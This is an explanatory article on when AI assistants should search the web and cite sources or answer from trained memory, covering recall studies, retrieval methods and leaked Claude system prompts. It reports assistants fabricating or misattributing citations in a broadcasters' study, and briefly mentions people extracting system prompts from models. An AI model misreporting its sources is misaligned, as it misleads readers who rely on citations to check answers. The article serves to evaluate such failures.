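# When an AI assistant should search and cite, and when it should answer from memory

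## What it means to answer from memory or from sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions from memory or from sources. When an assistant answers from memory, its language model uses only what is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. When it answers from sources, software fetches documents while the assistant is answering and adds them to the text the model reads before it writes. This is called retrieval, or search. An assistant that searches usually gives citations, which are links to pages that support its claims. Answer engines are products that routinely work this way. General assistants can do either, so somebody has to decide when they should search and what they should tell readers about where an answer came from. People disagree about both, and much of the disagreement is about how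 good memory is.

### How a model answers from memory

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After enough sentences about the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, the model can state that Oasis played its first gig there. The weights do not ordinarily record which page the fact came from, so a model answering from memory can cite only references that it also has to remember.

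A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it either continue the passage or answer a question about it. If the model was right more than half the time, they counted the fact as stored. Then they asked for the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play first, and which band first played at the Boardwalk?), and counted it as known only if the model passed on all four questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to produce 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even with "thinking", where the model writes out intermediate text before it answers.

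A wrong answer from memory does not always mean that the fact is missing, and searching is not the only way to correct it. By thinking before they answered, the models built to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce at once. The test somewhat overstates how well models remember facts, because companies are likely to favour Wikipedia in training and the test excludes facts that change.

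### Why memory fails

Facts that change are the most obvious problem. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026. The model was already about five months out of date at release, and any model becomes more out of date while it remains in use.

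*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two errors that look alike to a reader. It treats a changeable fact, such as who holds an office, as a list of holders with start and end dates. The error is stale recall if the model names someone who held the office during training but has since left, and confabulation if it names someone who isn't on the list. Stale recall is arguably harder for a reader to catch, because many old pages give the same answer.

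*LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from dated news events, found several partial knowledge cutoffs within a single model, because companies add knowledge at different phases of training. The cutoffs stated by companies and in models' own answers could differ from the measured ones by months or years. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, which makes them more likely to make up an answer.

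Rare facts are a separate weakness, and a newer training date does not remove it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, with no search, and had software check the results against catalogues of published work. Each reference got a score for being real, accurate and relevant, with 1 as the top. The researchers then fitted a curve to 16 of the models whose sizes they knew:

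quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training data), and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Based on the two coefficients, making a model ten times larger raises the predicted score about as much as moving to a topic with well over a thousand times as many scholarly works.

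They suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Facts repeated often in training produce a signal strong enough to stand out from this interference, while rare facts get lost in it. More parameters reduce the interference. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation, and the study is correlational, since nobody outside the companies can see the training data. Even so, the size of the gap is hard to dismiss. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

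Calderon and colleagues also found rare facts harder, but they attribute the difficulty to recall rather than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages, against 99.5% for the most-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones. The two studies may differ because they tested different degrees of rarity. The subject of even a little-read Wikipedia page is prominent compared with one on which there are 32 papers.

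Models recall exact details less reliably than general knowledge. A reference is correct only if its authors, title, year and journal are all correct, and models often get one of these wrong for a real paper or invent the whole reference.

### From memory to retrieval

The idea of giving a model something to read is older than the chat assistants. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a text-writing model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. A question became a vector too, and the system picked out the handful of passages whose vectors matched it best. The writing model then read the question together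 with each passage. The chance of giving answer y to question x was a weighted sum over the passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The RAG system scores an answer by multiplying how relevant each passage seems by how likely the answer is given that passage, then adding up the results. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, it gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time. A model answering from memory alone scored 34.5%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's writing model had 400 million. The researchers could also update what the system could answer, without retraining it, by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia.

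That system retrieved passages for every question, even when it didn't need them. In current assistants, search is a tool that the model can choose to call.

### One searched answer, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, gives a complete example in which the assistant looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The assistant writes that it will search, then writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's software runs the query and returns the Wikipedia article on Shannon, with its address, title, date of last update and content.

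The search results then go into the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it writes the next word, including the user's question, any instructions, and the conversation so far. The model's weights don't change. In newer versions of the tool, the model can first write a small program to filter the results so that only the relevant parts reach the context. After reading the results, the model can search again. Anthropic estimates that finding a single fact takes one to three searches, and comparing several things takes ten or more.

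Finally, the model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The answer includes a citation with the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. Here the quoted text gives Shannon's dates and profession but ends before any mention of Petoskey. The birthplace may well appear later in the article, but a reader who looks only at the quotation can check only the birth date.

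OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, another guide for developers, describes one method for adding citation links to an answer. The software gives each piece of source material a short identifier, such as "file1". Developers instruct the model to write that identifier, between special marker characters, after the text it supports. When the answer is finished, ordinary software finds the markers and turns them into links. Because the model generates the identifiers along with the rest of the answer, it can get them wrong. OpenAI warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more errors, and its suggested instructions forbid inventing identifiers. Software can catch an identifier that matches no document. But a citation is supported only if the document backs the claim, and checking that takes more work.

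Google gives developers the same kind of link in data that accompanies the answer. In its example, the model ran two search queries to answer who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The data links characters 0 to 85 of the answer, the sentence saying that Spain beat England, to one news page and the next sentence to two.

### Three separate decisions

Searching and citing involve three decisions for an assistant, and one does not always determine the others.

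One decision is whether to search. Anthropic has Claude search for things that are current, changing or outside its training data, and answer directly on established facts. By that standard, Claude doesn't need to search for Shannon's birth date unless the user asks it to. An earlier version of Google's documentation described a system that scored each request from 0 to 1 for how much it could gain from search, and searched if the score reached a threshold, 0.3 by default. A request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13, a request to suggest a toy for a two-year-old scored 0.36, and a request for the latest Formula 1 winner scored 0.97, so by default the system searched for the last two.

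Systems can over-search, which means searching when it does not improve the answer, or under-search, which means failing to search when it would. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a small model that other researchers had trained to use search with no penalty for using it. The model searched on every question, including the 27.6% that it could have answered correctly from memory. It got 39.4% right overall, compared with 27.6% for a version trained without search, so always searching can be wasteful and still be more accurate than never searching.

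The assistant also has to decide which claims to cite. A searched answer usually mixes statements from the pages with background and connecting remarks, and the assistant can cite all of these or only some. OpenAI advises citing only retrieved material that directly supports the text. A citation can point to a whole document, a passage or particular lines. OpenAI recommends passages for most systems, because citations to whole documents are imprecise for the reader and line numbers are harder for the model.

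The remaining decision is what to say about provenance, meaning whether a claim came from the model's memory or a retrieved document. A single phrase can draw on both. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote about Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, a retrieved passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but its influence then faded, and the writing model could complete the title from memory. An assistant can also search and then write a sentence that does not draw on the results, or answer from memory and say so without a citation. A citation is faithful if its source both supports the claim and influenced it, but the link alone cannot show that influence.

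### When a search is worth its cost

A toy rule helps to show what the first of these decisions depends on. Let p_m be the chance that the answer is right from memory, and p_s the chance that it is right after searching. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, V the value to the reader of having a source to check, and c the cost of the search. Answering from memory carries an expected loss of (1 − p_m) · L. Searching carries (1 − p_s) · L, plus the cost c, less the value V. Searching comes out ahead when

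(p_s − p_m) · L + V > c

Suppose the reader does not care about having a source, so V = 0, and a search carries a penalty of 0.5 in the same units as the loss. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Question | p_m | p_s | L | Gain from searching | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A settled fact | 0.95 | 0.97 | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| A fact that may have changed | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10 | 3.5 | Yes |
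| The settled fact, with more at stake | 0.95 | 0.97 | 100 | 2 | Yes |

The settled fact becomes worth looking up once L passes 25, even if memory is just as reliable as before. The same date may need checking for a court filing but not for a pub quiz. Google's score, as the company described it, left out L and measured only how much a request could gain from fresh information. A modest V can also justify a search, just as higher stakes can. At L = 10, any V above 0.3 is enough for the settled fact. If the search returns pages misleading enough to push p_s below p_m, it makes the answer worse, even if the search took no time or money.

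The search fee included in c is small. Anthropic charges one cent per search ($10 per 1,000). Reading the results can cost more than the search itself, because the customer pays for them as input and pays again on later turns of the conversation. The Shannon example used 6,039 tokens (word fragments) of input, which comes to about six cents at Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million. The reader's wait and the risk that a query leaks something private also count toward c.

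The main views on when an assistant should search differ on how large these terms are. Someone who thinks readers need to be able to check an answer will set V high and want a search nearly every time, while someone who trusts memory on settled matters will consider p_s − p_m too small to justify one. The views also differ on whether the terms can be known, especially p_m, because the model would have to estimate how reliable its memory is on a question before anyone has checked the answer.

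## The case for searching and citing by default

One view is that an assistant should normally search for answers to factual questions and link to its sources, answering from memory only when it has a good reason. Supporters argue that facts can change after training while the model's weights stay the same, so the model's confidence is a poor reason to skip a search. They add that citing a source lets readers check the answer and credits the people who did the reporting.

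### Why confidence is a poor guide

In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, instead of Leo XIV. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union include the case in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the ways assistants get news wrong.

Francis had been Pope for 12 years, so a great deal of training text named him as Pope. A model's confidence comes from such text, which stops at the knowledge cutoff. If Francis died after the cutoff, the model is still just as confident that he is Pope, because his death didn't change its weights.

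A simple formula shows how fast the problem grows. Let q be the chance that the model's answer was right at its cutoff, and suppose the fact changes at random, on average λ times a year. After t years, the chance that memory still gives the right answer is roughly

p_m = q · e^(−λt)

An office that changes hands every four years on average has a λ of 0.25. If the model had a 99% chance of being right about the holder at its cutoff, it has about a 77% chance one year later and 60% after two years. A confidence estimate drawn from the weights alone would stay at 99%. Suppose a search gives the right answer 97% of the time, and take a loss of 10 for a wrong answer and a penalty of 0.5 for searching, as in the earlier toy rule. After one year, searching reduces the expected loss from wrong answers by about 2, four times the penalty.

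This argument is easy to overstate, because a model can make a fair guess at λ and t. It usually receives today's date with the question, and it can learn from its training that popes die and prices rise. But it can't know whether this particular Pope has died. This favours a rule based on the kind of question over one based on the model's confidence in its answer.

Searching also isn't enough. ChatGPT got the Pope's name wrong even though the source it cited had the correct name. Microsoft's Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. That matched a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden had joined in 2024. An assistant that searches by default also has to trust a newer page over its memory and recognize when a page is out of date.

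### What readers and publishers gain

A right answer from memory can look identical to a wrong one. The toolkit's argument for sources is that no human editor checks an assistant's answer before the reader sees it, so the reader has to be able to check it. The toolkit accompanies a study in which 22 public broadcasters examined more than 3,000 answers to news questions and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Under its guidelines, assistants should always give sources for their key claims. It also describes six features of a well-sourced answer. The examples below are all failures from the study.

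| What good sourcing requires | An answer that fell short |
|---|---|
| Sources support all the key claims | Copilot gave no sources when asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator |
| Sources are relevant to the question | Perplexity, asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, listed a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak |
| Sources contain the specific information | ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that were in neither of its two sources |
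| Readers can easily find, open and check the sources | Copilot supported an English answer with a German-language documentary |
| The answer attributes its sources correctly | Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News on the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led there |
| The answer discloses affiliations and partisanship | Gemini explained how long Putin has been president using two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy |

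Only the third requirement is about whether the source supports the claim. A citation that meets it can still be useless to a reader who can't get past a paywall or read the language. Extra links don't help much. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in its answer.

Publishers have their own interest in accurate sourcing. Searching lets an assistant credit the reporter, which it usually can't do from memory, but it can also credit the wrong organisation. Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for stories that had come almost entirely from news agencies. Gemini linked to NRK articles that had never existed, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed its coverage of polarising topics.

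The broadcasters benefit from a rule that assistants should cite their sources, but most of the six requirements would help readers just as much. The toolkit covers only news, where facts change quickly and the source often matters, so it isn't evidence that an explanation of photosynthesis needs several links.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

The clearest example of a company moving towards this view is Anthropic's changing instructions to Claude in the system prompt, the text it places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is on.

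Outsiders therefore know about Claude's search rules only from leaks, in which people get the model to reproduce its instructions and post the result. The analysis *Case Study* compared extracted prompts from three earlier Claude models with the parts Anthropic had published, and found the core behavioural guidelines identical. This is good evidence that models can reproduce their prompts accurately, but it can't confirm the unpublished search rules.

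In May 2025, Claude's default was to answer from memory. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes from a leaked copy of its search instructions. Claude was to answer from its own knowledge when information was stable and search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. If it was unclear whether a question needed a search, Claude was to answer and then offer to search. PPC Land's *Claude AI system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms* describes a leaked prompt with a separate category for such questions, which Claude could answer well but on which newer information might help.

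By April 2026 the default had changed for questions about the present. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), a leaked copy dated April 22, has a section near the top headed "search first". Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a role, what something costs or whether a law still applies. The section includes the line "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search", and it rules out the earlier practice of answering and then offering to check.

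*Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an anonymous comparison, gives a rough date for the change. The section is missing from its March 20 copy of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt but appears in its April 17 copy of the Opus 4.7 prompt. The official text for Opus 4.7 is at least consistent with the change. Willison (2026) reported in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic wanted Claude to use its tools to find missing information before asking the user for it.

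The rule lasted for at least one more model. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a side-by-side comparison of leaked texts, includes the section for Opus 4.8 and shows an added rule that Claude should not end an answer by offering to look up something the user has already asked for. The section does not appear in the text for Claude Fable 5.

A person known as Pliny the Liberator leaked the Fable 5 prompt within about a day of the model's release on June 9, 2026, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Kuberwastaken, 2026), a copy posted by a GitHub user on June 10, contains detailed search rules in place of the blanket one. Under these rules, Claude should answer directly when it has reliable knowledge that won't have changed, and search when the answer depends on the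 current state of the world or, more generally, "when in doubt, or if recency could matter."

In practice, Fable 5 still has to search for most of what the blanket rule covered. In one worked example, Claude is to look up the US Social Security retirement age, even though Congress set the current schedule in 1983, because Claude can't be sure of current government rules from training. In another, it is to check whether Mark Walter is still chairman of the Dodgers. Claude should also search on questions that seem settled but use the present tense, such as whether a country is democratic.

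A separate rule in Fable 5's prompt requires Claude to search before answering any question that depends on a film, game or product it doesn't recognise, even if the user only asks whether a film is worth watching. Recognising a series or an author does not count as knowing their new release. This rule makes better use of the model's sense of what it knows than letting it skip a search when it is confident. A model that doesn't recognise a name probably lacks the information, but what it remembers about a familiar name may be out of date.

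The prompt also addresses the mistake ChatGPT made about the Pope. Claude should generally believe search results even when they are surprising, as with the unexpected death of a public figure. It should be more sceptical about subjects that attract conspiracy theories and about product recommendations, where websites compete to rank highly. In these cases, a bad page can mislead a model that would have been right without searching.

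Other parts of the text are hard to reconcile. One rule requires Claude to always check the current status of slow-changing matters such as laws and job roles, but a later reminder forbids it to search on topics that change slowly. The reminder presumably refers to topics such as history and biography, but Claude has to infer that.

The most recent changes leave the number of searches more to the model's judgment. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked prompts for Fable 5 and its September successor. The older prompt set the number of searches and other tool calls at one for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Under the newer prompt, Claude should use as many as it needs to answer well "and no more". Breunig suspects that earlier versions of Claude followed the numbers too literally.

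Anthropic's official system prompt for the same model, in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026; prompt in English), calls for caution about memory when search is off. Claude should give its latest information on current events, warn that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. It should also admit when it cannot verify a web address, figure or name it states. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noted that the search and citation guidelines were still missing from what Anthropic publishes.

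These prompts are only weak evidence that searching by default is the best policy. Willison observed that a system prompt often reads like a list of things the model used to do before the company told it not to. The April rule may have been a correction for a model that skipped too many searches, and Anthropic may have dropped it because the next model needed less correcting. The leaked texts contain no test results that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

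### Products and models built to look things up

Some companies build their products to always search, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Perplexity is the best-known answer engine of this kind. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, argued that every statement in an academic paper should rest on a citation or a result, and said that Perplexity applies this standard to chatbots. Perplexity goes further than ordinary retrieval by instructing the model to state only what it retrieves.

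Google makes a similar promise for AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in May 2024 that Google had built them to show only information supported by top web results. She was responding to a series of absurd answers, some of which drew on satire and forum jokes.

Strictly instructing an assistant to use only retrieved text doesn't guarantee that it will. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity named five of Putin's children without giving a source. It also claimed that the German news site Tagesschau had described Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page did not. The model may have drawn on memory or misread what it had retrieved. Either way, the reader could at least open the Tagesschau page and find the mistake.

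Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has gone further and questioned whether models should store so many facts. In a 2025 post on X he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for ability. It would not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up. Such a model could run all the time on a personal computer, responding quickly and keeping the user's data private.

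There is some evidence that searching by default could work. Small models are worst at recalling rare facts, as Smith and colleagues found, so they have the most to gain from looking things up. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system also beat a much larger model that answered from memory. But that comparison dates from 2020, and the largest models now store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

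Karpathy's proposal depends partly on the model recognizing when it lacks a fact. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described a core that would do this and then look the fact up. Searching by default was supposed to make that ability unnecessary, and a designer could still avoid relying on it by having the model search on every factual question. But a model also needs background knowledge to choose good queries and judge the results. Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, as a source on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, without mentioning that it was satire. A model with less general knowledge would presumably make more mistakes like this, so there is a limit to how many facts it can do without.

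### Cost, delay and settled questions

Critics say searching by default wastes money and time. A few cents per answer, trivial for one person, is a serious expense for a company that answers millions of questions.

The usual reply is that a wrong answer does much more harm than a search. If a search carries a penalty of 0.5 and a wrong answer a penalty of 10, searching is worthwhile once it improves accuracy by more than five percentage points, even if the reader has no use for the source. The leaked instructions for Fable 5 make the same comparison: "Searching costs seconds. Confabulating costs the user's trust." The leaked April prompt applies similar reasoning to Claude's search of past conversations, treating an unnecessary search as minor and a missed one as harmful to the user. The argument is less persuasive for questions where an error does the reader little harm, such as a film's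 running time.

Assistants can also limit the resources that searching uses. Under the Fable 5 rules, Claude searches once for a simple question and continues only if the result is inadequate. Filtering the results before the model reads them saves more, and Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* presents this as a way to improve accuracy too.

The delay is harder to remove, but answering first and offering to search doesn't necessarily avoid it. A reader who accepts the offer still has to wait for a second answer, and has already read one that may be wrong. To decide whether to accept, the reader has to guess whether the first answer is out of date, and someone who could judge that might not have needed to ask. This is probably the best argument for the change Anthropic made between 2025 and 2026.

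Needless searches on settled matters are the easiest problem to solve, because most versions of this view exempt such matters from searching. For a fact that never changes, λ is zero and memory does not decay. Fable 5's instructions forbid searching for the Pythagorean theorem, the date the US Constitution was signed, the origin of the Bloody Mary, or help with a simple Python loop. Claude shouldn't look up George Washington either, since his status will not change.

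Reasoning and writing are exempt for a different reason. A web page usually can't supply the next step of an original argument or a better opening for a wedding speech. Facts inside the writing can still need a search. For example, the assistant can write a tenant's letter to a landlord from memory, but it should look up the notice period the law currently requires.

It is not always obvious which facts are settled. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini gave no NOS links and justified this by calling the country's status a "fundamental fact" that is widely known. The answer has been the same for decades, but it could change, and the people most likely to ask are those who don't know it. Fable 5's exemptions have a similar gap. Under them, Claude should not search for "Who is Dario Amodei" because it already knows who he is. But an ordinary answer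 would include that he runs Anthropic, a current role of the kind the same instructions require Claude to verify.

The exemptions also fit the argument about accuracy better than the argument that readers should be able to check claims. Looking up a date that every reference book gives adds little accuracy, because the model almost certainly has it right, but a link would still let readers check it. Supporters who accept the exemption have to argue that the link is worth little because a reader who doubts a famous date can confirm it almost anywhere. That is plausible for the Constitution but much less so for an obscure battle, whose date is just as fixed but which the model is more likely to get wrong and the reader will find harder to check.

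## The case for searching only when memory is likely to fail

A model recalls some settled facts far more reliably than others, but a rule based on the kind of question treats them all alike. The rival view is that an assistant should search only when a search is likely to improve its answer, which depends on the particular question and on what the particular model can answer correctly from memory.

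Supporters of this view care most about p_s − p_m in the toy rule, which is how much a search improves accuracy. Lin and colleagues add that each search can expose the model to malicious text. A search also can't supply a detail that the user left out of an ambiguous question.

The view depends on good methods for estimating p_m and p_s in advance. Most methods estimate only p_m and assume that searching will help when p_m is low.

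### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks five possible outcomes of answering a question from best to worst. It gives only the order, so the values in this table are illustrative.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 4 |
| Hedged right answer | 3 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 |
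| Confident wrong answer | −6 |

If p is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6 on average, and a hedged one is worth 5p − 2. With these values, hedging is better than giving no answer when p is above 0.4, and answering confidently is better than hedging when p is above 0.8.

A search that raises p from 0.6 to 0.95 turns a hedged answer worth 1 into a confident answer worth 3.5, but one that raises p from 0.97 to 0.98 adds only 0.1, which may not be worth the wait. OpenAI tells its models to be as certain as they accurately can, using reasoning and tools where appropriate, and in this scheme the only purpose of a search is to increase that certainty.

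OpenAI gives the population of Paraguay as an example of a question that needs a search. It approves of the assistant searching the web and reporting an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025 from the statistics site Worldometer. It rejects an answer from memory that gives the 2022 census figure, 6,109,644, as the current population, because that figure is probably out of date.

The example is less clear than it looks because the difference in dates can't fully explain the gap between the two figures. The searched figure is 14% higher, far more than Paraguay could have grown in under three years. A better answer would have mentioned both figures.

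Two other examples involve MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. The string looks random, so a model that hasn't memorised it has almost no chance of guessing it. The MD5 of "hello" appears in programming tutorials all over the web, and OpenAI accepts an answer that simply states it. The MD5 of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend software that can compute the string. Answering the "gremlin" question with the string for "hello" is a violation, and OpenAI considers it worse if the assistant leaves out "I believe".

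Neither string will ever change, so both questions count as settled under the rules that Anthropic gave Claude. They differ only in whether the model has memorised the answer. (For "gremlin" a search might not help either, since the right tool is a calculator of sorts.)

The ranking and examples above come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 removed outdated guidance for models that came before reasoning models, clarified how to handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

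### Fame and special tokens

Well before OpenAI wrote its examples, researchers were looking for ways to tell which questions a model can answer from memory and which need a search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Alex Mallen and colleagues used a subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, to estimate how likely a model was to remember it. They built PopQA, a set of questions about subjects from the famous to the obscure. Models did well on famous subjects and badly on obscure ones. Retrieved text helped most with obscure subjects, but on famous ones it sometimes led models to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

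So the researchers had the system retrieve text only when a subject's page had fewer views than a set threshold. Otherwise, the model answered from memory. They chose a separate threshold for each type of question, such as occupation or birthplace, by trying different values on practice questions.

Searching only when the subject's page gets few views takes little compute, because the rule needs nothing from the model. But the model may not remember an obscure fact about a famous subject. A famous actor's page may get millions of views while the name of his first school appears on only a few sites. The rule also fails when a fact about a famous subject, such as the Pope's name, has changed since the model was trained.

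Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, has the model decide whether to search as it writes. They added special tokens to the model's vocabulary and trained it to write them among ordinary words. One kind of token indicates whether retrieval is needed. Once passages arrive, the model uses other tokens to grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the model's sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is.

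To train Self-RAG, the researchers had another model insert the tokens into example texts, and the main model learned to predict them like any other word. Each token has a probability, so a developer can change how often the system retrieves by moving a threshold. A developer can also make it favour sentences with strong support, which few later methods allow. However, Self-RAG needs a specially trained model, and many developers use models that somebody else built.

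### Measuring uncertainty in a short draft

*Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) proposed TARG, a method that needs no training. The model begins to answer without documents and stops after 20 tokens. For each token, the software checks the scores, called logits, that the model gave to all the words it could have written next. If other words scored nearly as high as the ones the model chose, the software retrieves five passages from Wikipedia and the model answers with them in its context. Otherwise the model answers from memory.

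One way to measure how close the contest was is entropy. If π_j is the probability of token j, the entropy at one step is

H = −Σ π_j · log π_j

Two tokens with equal chances give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it falls to 0.06.

The other main measure uses only the gap g between the highest logit and the second highest:

u = e^(−g/3)

If the top two tokens are tied, the gap is 0 and the score, u, is 1. With a gap of 3, the top token is about 20 times as likely as the runner-up, and the score is 0.37. With a gap of 9, the score is 0.05. The software averages u over the 20 tokens and searches if the average is above a threshold, τ.

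Wang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to putting a threshold on the average gap. That is true of a single token but not of a whole draft, because the exponential gives extra weight to near ties. Two tokens with gaps of 3 and 3 have an average score of 0.37, while two with gaps of 0 and 6 average 0.57, though the average gap is 3 in both cases. The extra weight is probably an advantage, since a factual answer often depends on a single name or date in an otherwise routine sentence.

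A developer can also use the threshold to limit how often the assistant searches. To search on 10% of questions, the developer runs the draft step on some practice questions and sets τ at the level that 10% of the scores exceed.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered correctly in three sets of factual questions. The share of questions that involved a search is in brackets.

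| Test set | Never search | Always search | Search by entropy | Search by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 74.4 (52.4%) | 83.8 (0.1%) |
| PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 (76.0%) | 36.6 (10.8%) |
| NQ-Open | 53.8 | 48.6 | 55.4 (13.2%) | 57.6 (0.8%) |

Entropy was a poor guide on two of the three. Wang and colleagues explain that models trained to follow instructions put most of the probability on one token even when they are wrong, so entropy varies little between questions. The gap varies more than entropy does.

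Searching can't explain most of the gap method's improvement over memory on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On TriviaQA, the score rose by 3.0 points with searches on 0.1% of the questions. Even if every search had turned a wrong answer into a right one, searching would have added only 0.1 points. On NQ-Open, the score rose by 3.8 points with searches on 0.8% of the questions. In another comparison, the method searched on about 15% of NQ-Open questions and still scored 57.6%. Most of the gain on these two datasets must come from some other difference between the runs. On PopQA, the searches could account for the whole gain.

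TARG's large lead over always searching is easier to explain. The retrieved passages did a lot of damage, and TARG mostly avoided them.

But that much damage is odd, especially on PopQA, where many of the subjects are obscure and retrieval should help. When Lin and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages to a smaller Llama model on the same test, its score rose from 16.4% to 35.7%. Wang and colleagues indexed only part of Wikipedia, so their system may often have found pages about similarly named subjects instead of the right ones. Searching selectively helps more when the search engine is worse, so an assistant with a good search engine may gain much less from it than this table suggests.

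A developer could also ask the model whether it needs to search. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama on NQ-Open. It searched on 32% of the questions and got 46.4% right, which is worse than either never searching or always searching. With Qwen, a small model from Alibaba, asking did as well as any other method with one retriever and slightly worse than never searching with another. So the scores a model assigns to its words seem to be a more reliable guide than its answer about whether it needs to search, at least in models this small.

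TARG depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues state explicitly. Let Δ be the change in accuracy from searching, which is p_s − p_m in the toy rule. They assume that, on average, Δ is zero or negative below some level of uncertainty and zero or positive above it. They acknowledge that some sets of questions may have no such level.

The assumption can fail for stale facts. A model can write "Francis" with a huge gap to the runner-up long after his death, and the method would then skip a search that would help. Ambiguous questions can cause the opposite failure. The gap may be small because the question has two readings, and a search can't settle which one the user meant. A developer could make the assistant always search on current matters, as the Paraguay example suggests, and use the gap to decide the rest.

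### Training a model to decide

Many current assistants can search in the middle of their reasoning, so developers can train them directly on when to search. In 2025, Jin and colleagues introduced Search-R1, a model trained to search through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts each training question with a search tool available and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, however many searches it used. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

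This is the model, described earlier, that searched on every question, and its reward helps explain why. In the toy rule, that reward amounts to setting both c and V to zero, so a search is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a right answer at all. Since searching helped on average and carried no penalty, the reward gave the model little incentive to learn when to skip it.

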